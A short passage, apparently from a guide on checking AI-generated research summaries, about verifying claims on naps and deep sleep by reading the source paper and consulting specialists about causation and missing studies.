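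A model could find the relevant passages for the reader, as the assistant did for the law students. The reader should still open the paper, because a quote may leave out the sentence that changes its meaning.

For claim 5, a reader could search the paper to see whether the researchers measured deep sleep. If they did, a specialist would need to judge whether deep sleep caused the improvement or merely increased at the same time. A model's explanation could sound convincing in either case.

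Claim 6 is the hardest to check because the evidence against it may be missing from the answer. Software can search for more trials, but a specialist may remember a larger trial that found no benefit, or know that most studies of naps tested only young adults. To make the best use of the specialist's time, the researcher could ask "Which important studies are missing?" before showing them the model's answer.
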